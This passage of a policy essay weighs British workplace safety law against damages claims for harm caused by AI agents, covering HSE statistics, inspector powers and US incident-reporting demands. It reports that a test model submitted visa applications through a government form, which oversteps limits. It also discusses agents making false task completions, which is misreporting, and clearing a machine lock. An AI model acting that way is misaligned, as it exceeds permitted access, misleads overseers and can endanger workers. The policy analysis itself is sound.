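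The timing also counts against giving the 1974 Act too much credit, because progress has slowed under the same general duties. HSE's *124 workers killed in work-related accidents in 2024/25* (2025) describes the rate as broadly flat over the last decade or so, leaving aside the pandemic. HSE has since called the 126 deaths in 2025/26 the lowest yearly number outside the pandemic, so it must have revised the earlier 124 upwards, though a difference of a few deaths between two years means very little.

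HSE has also compared Britain with 35 other countries and concluded that Britain is one of the safest places to work. The comparison relies on statistical models, and HSE warns against using it to rank countries. It did not test general duties against detailed rules, so it cannot show that other countries would do better by copying the 1974 Act.

Accident figures also miss harm that develops slowly. In 2024, 2,146 people in Great Britain died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, mostly because of exposure decades ago. That is 17 times the number of workers killed in accidents in 2025/26. An agent that set impossible schedules could harm people through years of overwork, and the accident figures would miss that harm too.

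The figures are consistent with general duties working well and are not evidence that those duties have failed. The California study is better evidence about enforcement because it had a comparison group.

### What an inspector could do about an agent

An HSE inspector can enter a workplace, question people and demand documents. Those powers may be enough for the conveyor, because the inspector needs only a list of the commands that the agent's account can send and someone to explain what each one does. Anyone who understands how to isolate a machine would see the danger in a command that clears a lock.

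Investigating the model's errors requires different skills. To find out whether an update had doubled the rate of false completions, a regulator would need staff who could design a test, run it thousands of times and tell a real change from chance. It could borrow those people from a specialist body, but it would still need to know when to call them, and a company that updates its model every month could change the model again before they finished testing.

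Logs could make the agent easier to inspect than the human planner it replaced, because a planner's reasons for releasing a lock may never be written down. But a log of commands shows only what the agent did. To find out why, an inspector would also need the notes the agent had read, its instructions and its model version, possibly from three different firms.

A foreign laboratory is the hardest firm to reach. HSE could order the British software house to stop using a model until it had seen test results, which might persuade the laboratory to supply them. A fine would be harder to enforce, because courts generally refuse to collect another country's criminal penalties. American courts often enforce foreign judgments for damages, however, so the technician might get money from a laboratory in California more easily than a British prosecutor could.

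An agent's unpredictable behaviour is a bigger obstacle to damages claims than to enforcing safety duties. The Taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless the law develops. A claimant in negligence has to show that the harm was foreseeable, but after *EGS* a safety prosecutor does not. If a firm argues in its defence that nobody can predict what the agent will do, that unpredictability is also a good reason to deny the agent access to the lock.

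### Washington's demand for incident reports

Inspectors also need to hear about failures, and the US federal government has begun to demand that AI companies report them. On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, issued a statement after Anthropic told the government that one of its test models had used official websites. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the model submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the State Department's public form. The department processed none of them.

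The Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". It also expected them to work with the owners of the affected systems to prevent repeat incidents, and called the process "not optional". *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on the labs.

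The demand is broader than British safety law in that it covers any harm. If an American laboratory's model deleted the contractor's records, the demand would cover the £400,000, whether or not the laboratory had been careless. But the statement included no penalty and gave victims no right to sue, so the contractor could only hope that the laboratory would pay.

The demand is also aimed at AI companies. The warehouse operator would be the first to learn that an agent had cleared a lock, but the statement does not call for such a firm to tell the laboratory or the government, so the laboratory might never find out.

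The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and other problems. The members also commissioned a report covering "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules.

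State laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI points out that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, and thinks it far from clear that the break-in at Hugging Face qualified.

That threshold is too high for prevention. In the earlier example, with 400 false completions for every five injuries, a rule requiring reports only of injuries would miss nearly 99% of the warnings.

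### The case for relying on damages

Damages clearly help the technician more than a fine on the firm would, because they can replace lost income and pay for medical care. They can also compensate for financial losses that safety law doesn't cover, particularly where a contract provides for them.

A damages system also doesn't need a regulator that understands language models. The injured person's lawyers have a reason to investigate, each side pays for its own experts, and a judge decides one case at a time on its facts. Deciding case by case is valuable in a new field, where an inspector might make thousands of firms take the wrong precaution at once. Insurers may also learn which agents cause claims and charge more to cover them.

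If firms have to pay for all the harm they cause, many will take sensible precautions without being ordered to. If every accident cost £2 million, firms that had to pay the full amount would have good reason to spend £120,000 removing the lock permission from the software house's product, because that would prevent £500,000 of expected harm.

If only one accident in ten were fatal, the change would prevent about £67,000 of harm, and leaving the permission in place and compensating the injured would be cheaper. Under negligence law, the firms might not have to pay compensation, because a court could decide that the change cost too much for the risk. Safety law would probably still require the change. Whether this makes safety law better depends on how much extra a society is willing to spend to avoid injuring people.

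Damages also deter a firm only up to the amount it can pay. A software house with £50,000 and no insurance has little more to lose from a £2 million claim than from a £50,000 one. An inspector could make the firm remove the agent's permission at a fraction of that cost. Compulsory insurance would help, provided the insurer checked what the agent could do before selling the policy.

Making developers liable without proof of fault would help more victims, but Kahn warns that it could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies to move into their customers' businesses. A laboratory that had to pay for the harm caused by every badly configured agent might prefer to configure them all itself. It would then have more control over the agents' permissions, but small software companies would lose work, and a mistake in one company's product could affect even more warehouses.

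The two systems can operate together, as they already do for ordinary machinery. The technician can sue the contractor while an inspector orders the software house to remove the permission from its other 49 customers' agents. A judge hearing the technician's claim would normally deal only with the accident.
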